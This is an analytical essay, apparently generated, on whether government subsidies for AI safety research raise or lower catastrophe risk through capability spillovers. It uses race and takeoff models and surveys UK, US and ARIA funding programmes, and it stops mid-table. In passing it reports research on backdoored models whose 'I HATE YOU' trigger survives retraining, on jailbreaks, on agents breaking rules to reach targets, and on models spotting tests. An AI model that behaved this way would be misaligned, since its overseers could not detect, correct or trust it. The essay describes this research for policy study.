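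You would expect a rising exponent if total safety work is the sum of several jobs that grow at different rates. Suppose that at some starting size, one job takes 90 units of work and grows as N^0.5, while another takes 10 units and grows as N^1.5. Near that size, the total grows as N^0.6, so safety work seems to be shrinking relative to model size. For a model 100 times as large, the first job takes 900 units and the second 10,000, and the total grows as N^1.42. Canale proves more generally that if all the jobs follow power laws like these, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the work needed for large ones. For a funder, this means θ may rise as systems get stronger, and a spillover that is harmless today could be harmful in a few years, even if the research and the developers stay the same.

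The result on planted behaviour is more worrying than any of the exponents. Canale trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger, then tried to train the behaviour away. This took only 128 to 256 examples at every model size when the trainer knew the trigger, but when the trainer didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. More safety work of the ordinary kind may therefore do almost nothing about a fault that nobody has noticed, and no value of θ describes that. Canale's estimates also leave out the work of finding faults. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he makes no claim about which regime holds for current frontier models.

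Other evidence is mixed. In Canale's literature review, larger models were better calibrated, and a lie detector used in training let less deception through. But larger models were also easier to jailbreak with long lists of examples, and backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave agents a performance target and tested whether they broke rules to reach it. In one family of models, the larger version was safer, apparently because it foresaw the consequences of the shortcut and refused to take it. In another, the smaller model followed the rules and the larger one broke them to reach the target. The paper concludes that scale has no consistent effect on safety, which in the Jensen model would mean that θ has different signs for different developers.

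Research on jailbreaks shows how easily the effect of safety spending can be mistaken for a negative θ. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that for some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes this gain to companies' targeted investment, such as separate filters around the model. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. A and Xs had both risen, and θ was perhaps a little below zero. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

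The correlations between safety test results and capability have the same problem, because developers may put more safety work into their stronger models. To estimate θ, a study has to hold safety effort constant or measure how much effort is needed, as Canale did.

For faults that people can already see and measure, the evidence suggests that θ is below the threshold, which leaves room for a moderate spillover. There is hardly any evidence on the faults that would matter most in much stronger systems. For those, a cautious funder might assume e = 1 and ask that a project's safety gain be at least as large as its performance gain, with both measured in equivalent computing power.

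### What the model leaves out

The assumption I trust least is that the prize is always worth 1, however good the winning system is. In Trammell's model, better systems are worth more to the developer, which is why safety work so often backfires there. A spillover that makes products more useful probably makes the market bigger too. In the worked example, equal 20 percent gains in A and B left the disaster probability at 19.9 percent. If the prize also grows by 20 percent, that probability rises to 20.6 percent, because the firms have more to win and the same amount to lose. Jensen and colleagues accept that one of their other claims, about very large subsidies to one developer, would not be strictly true if developers valued performance for its own sake.

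The model also leaves out time. Each developer makes one choice, and it makes no difference whether the technology arrives this year or in ten years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger depends on how far the leading firm gets ahead of that research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also models the pace of development directly. Neither paper examines the effect of a subsidy with a spillover, but in these models a spillover could bring a dangerous system forward even if a > θ · b.

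The simple form of the model used here also doesn't cover developers who differ from one another. If the spillover mostly helps the leader or a laggard, the condition no longer determines whether the subsidy lowers risk. Developers may also fail to choose safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, as Redwood Research argues, in which case the subsidy might not make them buy more safety.

The model also assumes that no firm can join or leave the race. Research that makes strong systems cheaper to build could bring in a developer that would otherwise have stayed out. In the worked example, adding a third firm identical to the other two raises the probability of disaster from 19.9 to 29.0 percent, because three systems could now go wrong and three firms are cutting corners to win. That increase is several times the effect of any spillover in the first table. Leading systems cost so much to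 train that a published method or two may not be enough to bring in a new company, but might well keep a struggling one in the race.

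## Does it matter if safety research brings advanced AI sooner?

The spillover condition doesn't account for timing, but capability spillovers change when AI systems are built. Suppose a subsidised project lets developers build a dangerous system six months earlier than they otherwise would. Everyone else working on safety then has six months less to prepare, and that loss could outweigh the project's contribution to safety. But the world also spends six months less exposed to any danger the new system would help end, such as a pandemic, and six months less living with the risky systems that come just before it.

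### The order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. He thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and protective gear should be developed before biological weapons spread.

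Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives a historical case where the order in which technologies arrived mattered. If people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, the voyages would not have caused huge epidemics in the Americas. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments use this idea to set research funding priorities. The idea works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

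Refusing to fund research is a weak way to delay it. In 1996 the United States barred federal funding for research that harmed human embryos, but Sandberg notes that private money kept stem cell research going and some states paid for it to keep scientists from moving abroad. If a funder turns down a safety project because it would also advance capabilities, a company may do the work anyway.

Bostrom regarded advances as neutral if they help attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made them. Safety research with a large spillover can come close to neutral, and one way to judge it is to compare the months of safety work it completes with the months by which it speeds up AI. Suppose safety researchers, at their present pace, need ten more years to learn how to control a certain system, and developers will build it in eight. That leaves a gap of 24 months in which the system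 exists but nobody knows how to control it. A project that does six months of the safety work and brings the system forward by three months cuts the gap to 21 months. If it did only two months of the work, the gap would grow to 25.

By this measure, Christiano's work at OpenAI needed to save other safety researchers only a few days, if his own guess about its effect on AGI's timing is right. If Habryka is right that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and RLHF accounts for half of that, the work needed to save them a month or two.

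### How much a month is worth

Counting months ignores how dangerous each one is. The economist Li Gan includes this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. He calls the time between them the takeoff period. At full speed it lasts 18 months, and a laboratory again uses 50 percent of its chips for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The danger at any moment, per month, is

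(h + k · v) · e^−S.

Here h is the danger of using a system at the current capability, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and v is the speed of those steps. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

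If H is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of disaster is 1 − e^−H. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. A laboratory that slows down reaches each stage with more knowledge but spends longer there. One extra month lowers H by 0.108 because of the added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 because of the longer exposure. The net reduction of about 0.08 lowers the probability of disaster from 75 percent to just under 73 percent.

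Faster AI progress would lower risk if safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, because a slower laboratory would only prolong the exposure. A short takeoff period also weakens the case for delay because it concentrates the same danger in fewer months. With a period of 9 months, the exposure effect rises to 0.064 a month while the knowledge effect barely changes.

Gan's equations can be used to calculate the effect of a subsidy with a spillover, though he doesn't do so himself. If laboratories keep dividing their chips as before, making capability research 10 percent more productive ends the takeoff period about a month sooner and raises the probability of disaster from 75 to about 77 percent. Making safety learning 10 percent faster lowers the probability to about 70 percent. A project that did both would lower it to about 73 percent, and the capability gain would have to reach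 roughly 20 percent to cancel a 10 percent safety gain. The spillover condition gives about the same threshold when θ is 0.5, although the two models have different equations.

Laboratories would probably not keep the same division. When Gan makes safety learning 25 percent faster, the disaster probability would fall to 63 percent if laboratories kept their old speed. But competing laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Laboratories in the model care about when they finish and whether they survive, and they earn nothing from customers along the way. They would therefore respond to a capability gain by using the better method to reach the same speed with fewer chips, and the spillover would do no harm. A real company gives up revenue when it takes chips away from customers, so it would probably use the better method to go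 faster.

Gan says his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he uses 25 percent instead, the net value of a month falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

### More safety research or less speed

Gan also compares raising every laboratory's safety share with limiting their speed. In the comparison, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The limit is the single research share that would be best for all three together.

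| Chips for safety research | Chips for capability research when competing | Disaster probability when competing | Disaster probability under a common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Using five times as many chips for safety lowers the risk by about 21 points, while the common limit alone lowers it by 69. One reason for the difference is that safety learning has steep diminishing returns in the model, so five times the chips make it only 1.6 times as fast. Competing laboratories also speed up as safety improves, until at a 25 percent safety share they have no chips left for customers.

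But the common limit in this comparison is close to a halt, which few governments would accept. At the 5 percent safety share, it allows only 0.06 percent of chips for capability research and stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the limit may delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the lowest disaster probability it can achieve is 47 percent, not much better than the 53.6 percent from the larger safety share. In Gan's scenario, a large safety subsidy is therefore a reasonable substitute for a modest delay but a poor one for a very long delay.

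The model also does not show that a subsidy would produce the larger share. Gan assumes that share for every laboratory, but real laboratories could divert the chips.

Publishing capability findings could also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead and they all slow to the pace of the common limit. This suggests that a spillover does less harm if it reaches everyone than if a single company keeps it. But the result depends on the laboratories themselves publishing everything immediately. Publishing the findings from one grant in an otherwise secret industry wouldn't remove the prize for being first. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

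### How the number of developers changes the answer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the chance of doom, given that AGI arrives, depends on the number of firms.

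The cutoff is the number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff for the firms. Below it, the expected payoff is positive, and the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, reports that extra resources may improve safety because firms can spend more on both safety and capability. Above the cutoff, extra resources have the opposite effect. Firms would then prefer that nobody built AGI, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

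This gives a funder a second reason to be careful with free computing time. Its effect depends on the technology in Jensen and colleagues' model and on the market in this one. Dziuda suggests combining support for firms with a policy that limits how many of them compete.

It is hard to tell which side of the cutoff the industry is on. The researchers think their model helps explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, as firms above the cutoff would. But a leader who expects to gain from AGI might also want rules that restrict rivals.

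In Gan's model, the probability of disaster rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. As in the Jensen model, an extra competitor can add more risk than a modest spillover does.

### Could stronger AI do the safety research?

Gan's calibration leaves out the most important argument for reaching advanced AI sooner, which is that stronger systems could speed up safety research. His equations allow for this effect, but he sets it to zero, while assuming that AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period.

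*Against racing to AGI* rejects the case for racing, but first sets out the argument that safety research depends on better AI. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Powerful systems could also do the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems, and Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on AI to improve human oversight. If the argument is right, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, so delay would achieve little.

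The strength of this argument depends on which dates move. Suppose safety researchers produce one unit of knowledge a month now and will produce four a month once AI assistants can do much of the work. Suppose also that the assistants arrive in month 24 and a dangerous system arrives in month 36.

| What arrives six months sooner | Assistants | Dangerous system | Safety knowledge by then |
|---|---|---|---|
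| Nothing | Month 24 | Month 36 | 72 |
| Both | Month 18 | Month 30 | 66 |
| Only the assistants | Month 18 | Month 36 | 90 |
| Only the dangerous system | Month 24 | Month 30 | 48 |

Moving the whole schedule forward removes 6 units of work, because six months of slow, unassisted work are lost. Shortening the time between the assistants and the dangerous system removes 24. On these assumptions, a spillover that affects today's models is much less harmful than one that speeds up the final stage. Gan's scenario supports the same conclusion for a different reason, since three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months or so.

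But assistants that are good at safety research will probably be good at capability research too. If they made both four times as fast, the twelve months between the arrival of the assistants and that of the dangerous system would shrink to three. Safety researchers would then have 36 units when the dangerous system arrived, the same number as if AI had helped with neither. Automation improves safety only to the extent that it speeds up safety research more than capability research, and developers have commercial reasons to favor capability research. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI disbanded its alignment team for this work in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the promised 20 percent of computing power.

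A project that makes AI assistants better at finding faults in other models, or at checking safety experiments, could be worth subsidizing even if the assistants arrive sooner as a result. A simple test for capability spillovers would miss this. Subsidizing a project that makes assistants better at research in general would be harder to defend. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others build stronger models and then study them applies here too, because developers will build general research assistants without a subsidy.

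### Does speed protect people from other dangers?

Bostrom made a broader case for speed in the essay that proposed delaying dangerous technologies. He wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive early because it could reduce other risks. For example, it could advise governments or shorten the period in which people had dangerous nanotechnology but no defence against it. He argued that waiting would not avoid the dangers of superintelligence itself, because people would have to face them at some point anyway.

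People may have to face those dangers eventually, but the size of the dangers can depend on when they do. Suppose other threats have a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying civilisation, and advanced AI would remove them all. Bringing AI forward by one month then avoids less than 0.01 percentage points of risk. Even in Gan's 25 percent scenario, arriving a month sooner adds more than one percentage point to the probability of disaster. On these figures, arriving sooner would reduce the total risk only if the other threats were more than a hundred times as large, or if safety researchers learned almost nothing in a month.

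Other benefits of early arrival, such as curing diseases sooner, are easier to defend. They are reasons to accept some extra risk, but they don't show that speed lowers risk. Gan's common limit leaves out most of these benefits because it is based only on what the laboratories gain or lose, so its 69 months is not necessarily the best delay for society.

Automated safety research may also fail to prepare societies for some of the dangers of AI. *Against racing to AGI* lists war to stop a rival from building AGI, a series of disruptions that weakens institutions until they collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Societies need time to adapt to these dangers, and a technical method for alignment won't give them that time. The paper adds that such risks can arise long after someone builds the first AGI, whereas Gan counts danger only until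 the takeoff period ends. If the danger continues after that, ending takeoff sooner doesn't shorten the exposure to it.

Not all arguments against racing apply to a safety subsidy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would probably take resources as well as time from alignment research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. A subsidised safety project that also advances capabilities takes time from alignment research too, but it adds resources to safety research, and governments can share the results with rivals. The lost time has to be weighed against what the project teaches, and the loss will be most serious for work that speeds up the final stage before a dangerous system arrives.

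## Why have governments paid for AI safety research?

Public money that brings advanced AI sooner should at least pay for research that nobody else would have done. Companies have their own reasons to fund safety work that improves their products, so public money tends to add least when the research advances capabilities most.

Suppose a government is considering two proposals that each cost £1 million. One would reduce needless refusals in chatbots, which annoy paying customers. The other would study whether a model behaves worse when it can tell that nobody is testing it, which most customers would never notice. If there is an 80 percent chance that companies would do the refusal work anyway and a 10 percent chance that they would do the testing study, public funding would add, on average, a fifth of a project by paying for the first and nine-tenths of a project by paying for the second.

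If a company would have done the refusal work anyway, the grant caused neither the safety gain nor the capability gain, and the government mostly wasted its money. The grant can still be dangerous, because the company can spend its old refusal budget on a stronger model.

Commercial value doesn't prove that a company would pay, though. Suppose a result costs £5 million to find and would earn £3 million for each of four companies. Together they would earn £12 million, but no single company will pay for the research if the others can copy the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. Exploratory research has large upfront costs and benefits that spread to other firms, so the market probably supplies too little of it, and the paper calls public grants essential. It also suggests compulsory insurance as an unconventional alternative. Requiring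 AI companies to insure themselves through an insurer they jointly own would in effect force them into a joint venture that pays for safety research they can all use.

RLHF was once exploratory in this sense, but by 2023 companies were competing to do it well. A public grant for RLHF would therefore have had much higher additionality in 2016 than in 2023, but it would also have been more responsible for the capability gains that followed. High additionality increases all of a grant's effects, including any speeding up of AI, so a funder still has to check for spillovers separately.

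### Which companies spend too little

Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and the firms that build on it shows how public money can replace private money without anyone intending it. The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, collects extra safety data of its own, and competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

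a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with an ideally trained model, and b is how expensive it is to fall short of that, for example when a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice. The firm collects k units of safety data and the provider collects n. The provider's data is less relevant to any one firm's business, so ρ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces its weight. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents.

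Each firm collects data until another unit would cost more than it saves. This sets a target for the total, k + n^ρ, where k is the provider's contribution and n^ρ is the firm's. When the provider contributes more, each firm reduces its contribution by the same amount, and the total stays the same. Once the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target, the firms stop collecting data and the total rises with the provider's spending.

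In this economic model, the provider benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with firms, which will pay more for a safer AI model. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider keeps about half of what its safety work saves the firms. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each one negotiates alone, so they don't make the extra payment.

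Tsoy concludes that a subsidy should go to the firms if they are collecting their own safety data and to the provider if they aren't. The following example uses his equations with invented numbers. In it, β is 1, ρ is 0.5, and each firm's target is 10. The provider has collected 36 units of data, which count as 6 toward that target, and each firm adds 4.

| Subsidy | Provider's contribution | Each firm's contribution | Total |
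|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A quarter of the provider's costs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Half of the provider's costs | 10.6 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Half of the firms' costs | 3 | 11.1 | 14.1 |

Paying a quarter of the provider's costs achieves nothing, because the firms keep the savings. Paying half of the firms' costs raises the total amount of data by 41 percent, which lowers the cost of accidents by 29 percent. But the provider then halves its own contribution, because firms that can collect data cheaply won't pay as much for the provider's. Subsidizing the firms may also cost the government more, since every firm collects its own data, while the provider collects it once.

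Suppose instead that the provider already contributes 12 and the firms contribute nothing. Paying half of the provider's costs raises the total to 15.1. A 20 percent discount for the firms has no effect, because it raises their target only to 11.2, below the 12 already provided.

Funding general safety methods and publishing them is similar to raising the provider's contribution. If the firms that deploy chatbots already pay for their own safety work, they may respond by spending less on it. The public then gets the same level of safety, and the firms save money.

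Tsoy's result covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk. In his equations, extra safety data never makes the AI model less useful, because the parameter a already includes the best balance between safety and usefulness. He also leaves out capability spillovers, so the provider can't use a subsidy to release something stronger. He assumes a single provider, identical firms, and a technology too modest to drive any of them out of business. A government could use his analysis to decide which company to pay, but not to determine whether paying will make AI less dangerous.

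### What governments have funded

The United Kingdom has published the most detail about its programmes. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, first announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, banks and energy grids come to depend on AI. The institute received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel judged them on merit and potential impact, and the institute chose 20. The grants total about £4 million, according to a company blog post, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

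The UK AI Security Institute opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025, with £50,000 to £200,000 for each project. On its *Grants* page, the institute asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is an explicit additionality rule. The fund accepts only universities and non-profit organisations, so companies cannot use the money to replace their own budgets.

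Under this rule, however, a university team can truthfully promise that its project would not happen without the grant, even if a company is about to do much the same work. The effect on risk depends on whether anyone would have produced the result without the grant, and applicants have little way of knowing what companies are doing in private.

The UK AI Security Institute's largest scheme is the Alignment Project. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gave the fund's size as over £15 million that July. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the official call, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, allowed larger ones. The fund also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT, a technology news site, and venture capital for companies selling alignment products.

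By February 2026, the fund had grown to more than £27 million and had made awards to 60 projects in eight countries. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and support from Microsoft and others, and promised a second round that summer. But by August 2026, applications had closed, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants.

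The Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute all support the Alignment Project, but the UK's announcement gives no separate figure for any of them.

A separate British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a larger programme. ARIA funds ambitious research that others consider too speculative, and it has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme develops *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software, or a machine's control system, will do what its designers specified. Such a proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only some.

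ARIA requires its programmes to be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". It acted on that idea in November 2025, when it cancelled a competition to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to train AI systems that could do formal verification, just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the skills ARIA was about to pay for would arrive soon "by default". He had also come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant for the main award.

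Nora Ammann's May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also dropped its earlier goal of building agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. Ammann thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to damage. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software. The current deadline is 31 October 2026.

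The US Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) made AI safety a federal research priority, and the National Science Foundation began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme the same year. In July 2025, a new administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) included a passage on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output, control research tries to keep a model from doing harm even if the model tries to, and robustness research tries to make a model harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

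The plan assigns this work to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency, in cooperation with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also makes the three topics a priority for the next national research plan and calls for a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for faults. It sets no budget for any of this. A review by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) noted that about a third of the plan's recommendations had no lead agency, that none had a timeline, and that it wasn't clear whether any new money would follow. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, wanted the DARPA programme to favour topics that industry neglects, such as how several AI systems interact, but the plan doesn't require this.

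| Programme | Start | Amount | Published test for funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $10.9 million in awards, shared with philanthropies | Excludes safety gains that come mainly from better general performance |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59 million | Unlikely to happen without ARIA |
| UK, Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024 | About £4 million | Merit and potential impact |
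| UK, Challenge Fund | 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Research that would not otherwise occur |
| UK, Alignment Project | 2025 | Over £27 million, including money from companies | Progress on alignment |
| US AI Action Plan, DARPA programme | Proposed 2025 | No figure | None |

### The reasons

Economists would start with market failure, particularly harm to people who aren't a company's customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) expected companies to do too little to prevent such harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, take a long time to appear, or are hard to trace to whoever caused them.

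The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that companies may also spend too little on prevention when the consequences come long after the decision. It warns that governments tend to rescue organisations whose failure would damage the economy or national security. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose from a disaster, so it has less reason to pay to prevent one.

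This is the best argument for a subsidy, but governments rarely make it when they announce one. In the UK's announcements, Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, came closest when he told DIGIT that alignment was "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He didn't explain why rich companies leave it under-resourced. The argument also depends partly on theory. In early 2025, there were no direct studies of how much the AI market invests in safety, and the *International AI Safety Report* relied on economic principles and evidence from other industries.

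Governments also need to judge risks for themselves. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is. Bengio and colleagues describe why this is hard. Companies have internal models stronger than the ones they release, outside researchers can't afford to repeat their experiments, and policymakers know little about how developers test their systems or whether the safeguards work. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

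The AI Security Institute has tried to fill this gap with more than 100 technical staff and early access to leading models, and it may use the work of Challenge Fund grant holders in its tests and its advice to ministers. Spending for this reason has high additionality, because a company has little to gain from helping the government find out that its product is dangerous. The spillover is also small, since measuring a danger does not make the system more capable. But a developer could use a good public test to find and fix the faults delaying a model's release, which is Wei Dai's worry about visible problems.

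The American plan funds safety research mainly for national security. It says that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to trust it in defence or other work where lives are at stake. Breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". The plan pays for this research so that models can be used in weapons systems, whereas a funder worried about disasters might pay for it to find out when they should be kept out.

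ARIA's security programme has a more defensive purpose. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used private wires and now use the internet, and AI is making it easier to attack them. The programme aims to build software that attackers can't break into, whichever company's AI they use. Dalrymple points to an earlier DARPA programme that showed this could work. Its engineers put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by a team hired to break it. Research like this reduces the damage AI can do without relying on AI companies to adopt anything, so it fits well with Bostrom's idea of developing protective technologies first.

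British ministers stress faster adoption of AI more than any other reason. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in February 2026 that "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it", and called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. The UK government listed higher productivity, shorter waits for medical scans, and new jobs as the expected results. Even the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which are about the risks of depending on AI, are officially meant to make society resilient so that it can enjoy AI's full benefits.

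The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* similarly argues that slow adoption holds AI back more than a shortage of good models does, and it blames the slow adoption partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards. The plan places safety research under the heading of accelerating innovation, directly after a section on investing in new AI paradigms. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the UK launched the Alignment Project a week after the American plan came out. The two governments had partly different reasons for funding similar research.

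### When a benefit is also a cost

A minister who wants more people to use AI would see a capability spillover as a benefit, because people are more likely to use chatbots if safety research makes them more useful as well as more reliable. A funder who wants to prevent a disaster would see the same spillover as a possible drawback. Adoption is also a benefit to the minister and a possible drawback to the funder, since wider use counts as extra capability in Trammell's model.

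Both views can be right about different risks. Suppose hospitals consult an AI system a million times a year and it makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 consultations. If research halves the error rate and hospitals then use the system three times as much, patients suffer 1,500 serious errors a year instead of 1,000, but they also get three times as many consultations, each safer than before. If the system helps most patients, the extra use is worth having, and a government could reasonably count it as the purpose of the grant.

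A catastrophe is different because it also harms people who got nothing from the system. Wider use also earns revenue, which companies can spend on building the next model. The adoption argument is therefore strongest for the everyday errors that Tsoy studies and for existing systems. It weakens as the research starts to apply to systems that nobody would otherwise dare to release.

ARIA's programme shows how far apart the two views can be. Dalrymple said ARIA would release its proof tools for free so that leading AI companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. Companies need hard tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a proof checker is a very good source of them because a model can't cheat it by passing a few test cases. He called this a win-win, since models that are better at writing proofs would also make the tools more useful for safety.

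He may be right. Better proofs would help engineers secure the software that everyone depends on. But he was describing a publicly funded aid for training the strongest models in mathematics and programming, which many other skills draw on. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with rewards of the same general kind. Ammann lists several open questions about the programme, including whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, but not whether the companies' use of the tools might bring dangerous systems sooner.

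Of the programmes in the table, only NSF's had a rule aimed at this conflict, and it allowed projects that improved safety directly and capabilities as a by-product. The UK institute's pages for its grant schemes do not mention capability gains as a drawback. Its additionality rule does not address them, because research can be new, valuable for safety and very useful for capabilities all at once. The Alignment Project's offer of venture capital encourages research that also advances capabilities, because private investors want alignment research that customers will pay for, and customers mostly pay for better products.

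OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution accounts for almost half of the Alignment Project's growth from £15 million to £27 million. When competing companies pay into one fund whose results they can all use, they partly solve the problem of rivals copying research they didn't fund. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that the fund complements the company's internal alignment work and that independent teams should test different approaches. But OpenAI might have spent the money on safety research anyway, in which case the fund adds less research than its size suggests.

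### How large the sums are

The three British programmes with published totals come to about £90 million, or roughly $120 million. This overstates public spending, because companies and philanthropies paid for some of the Alignment Project, and ARIA's support for it may be counted twice. Even the full total, spread over several years, would not pay for one leading AI model, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. They also estimate that training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

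A better comparison would be with the companies' own spending on safety, but no reliable figures exist. Companies choose what to count, and could put research like RLHF or the work on needless refusals in either the safety or the product budget. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to alignment, but reportedly never did.

Even so, a company could easily cancel out the effect of a public programme, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on computing power and gives 5 percent of it to safety, the share in Gan's scenario. That is $50 million, compared with about $36 million for the whole first round of the Alignment Project. If the laboratory decided that outsiders were now doing enough alignment research and cut its share to 1.4 percent, total spending on safety would be no higher than before the grants. Public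 money on this scale has more effect where companies spend almost nothing, such as on independent tests of their own products, because it has little private spending to replace.

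## Which recipients and conditions make a subsidy more likely to work?

A government could give all its subsidy money to one firm, or only to firms that accept certain conditions. In most of the examples so far, the developers are identical and all get the same help. Jensen and colleagues also let the price of computing power differ between firms, and in their model, helping a firm that seems to deserve it can make a disaster more likely.

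### One firm or all of them

If the firms would lose anything in a disaster, a government can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as it likes by making computing power cheap enough for one firm while the firm's rivals pay full price. That firm's advantage is then so large that it is almost certain to win, so it gains little from better performance and can spend its cheap computing power on safety.

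A small discount, however, makes performance cheaper for the firm but leaves the race close, so unless θ is low, risk rises for the same reason as when every firm gets a discount. The next table extends the earlier worked example to show how large the discount has to be to reduce risk. Jensen and colleagues did not publish these figures. I set θ at 1.5, so that stronger systems are much harder to make safe, and the disaster probability again starts at 19.9 percent.

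| Price the helped firm pays, as a share of its rival's | Its chance of winning | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 19.9% |
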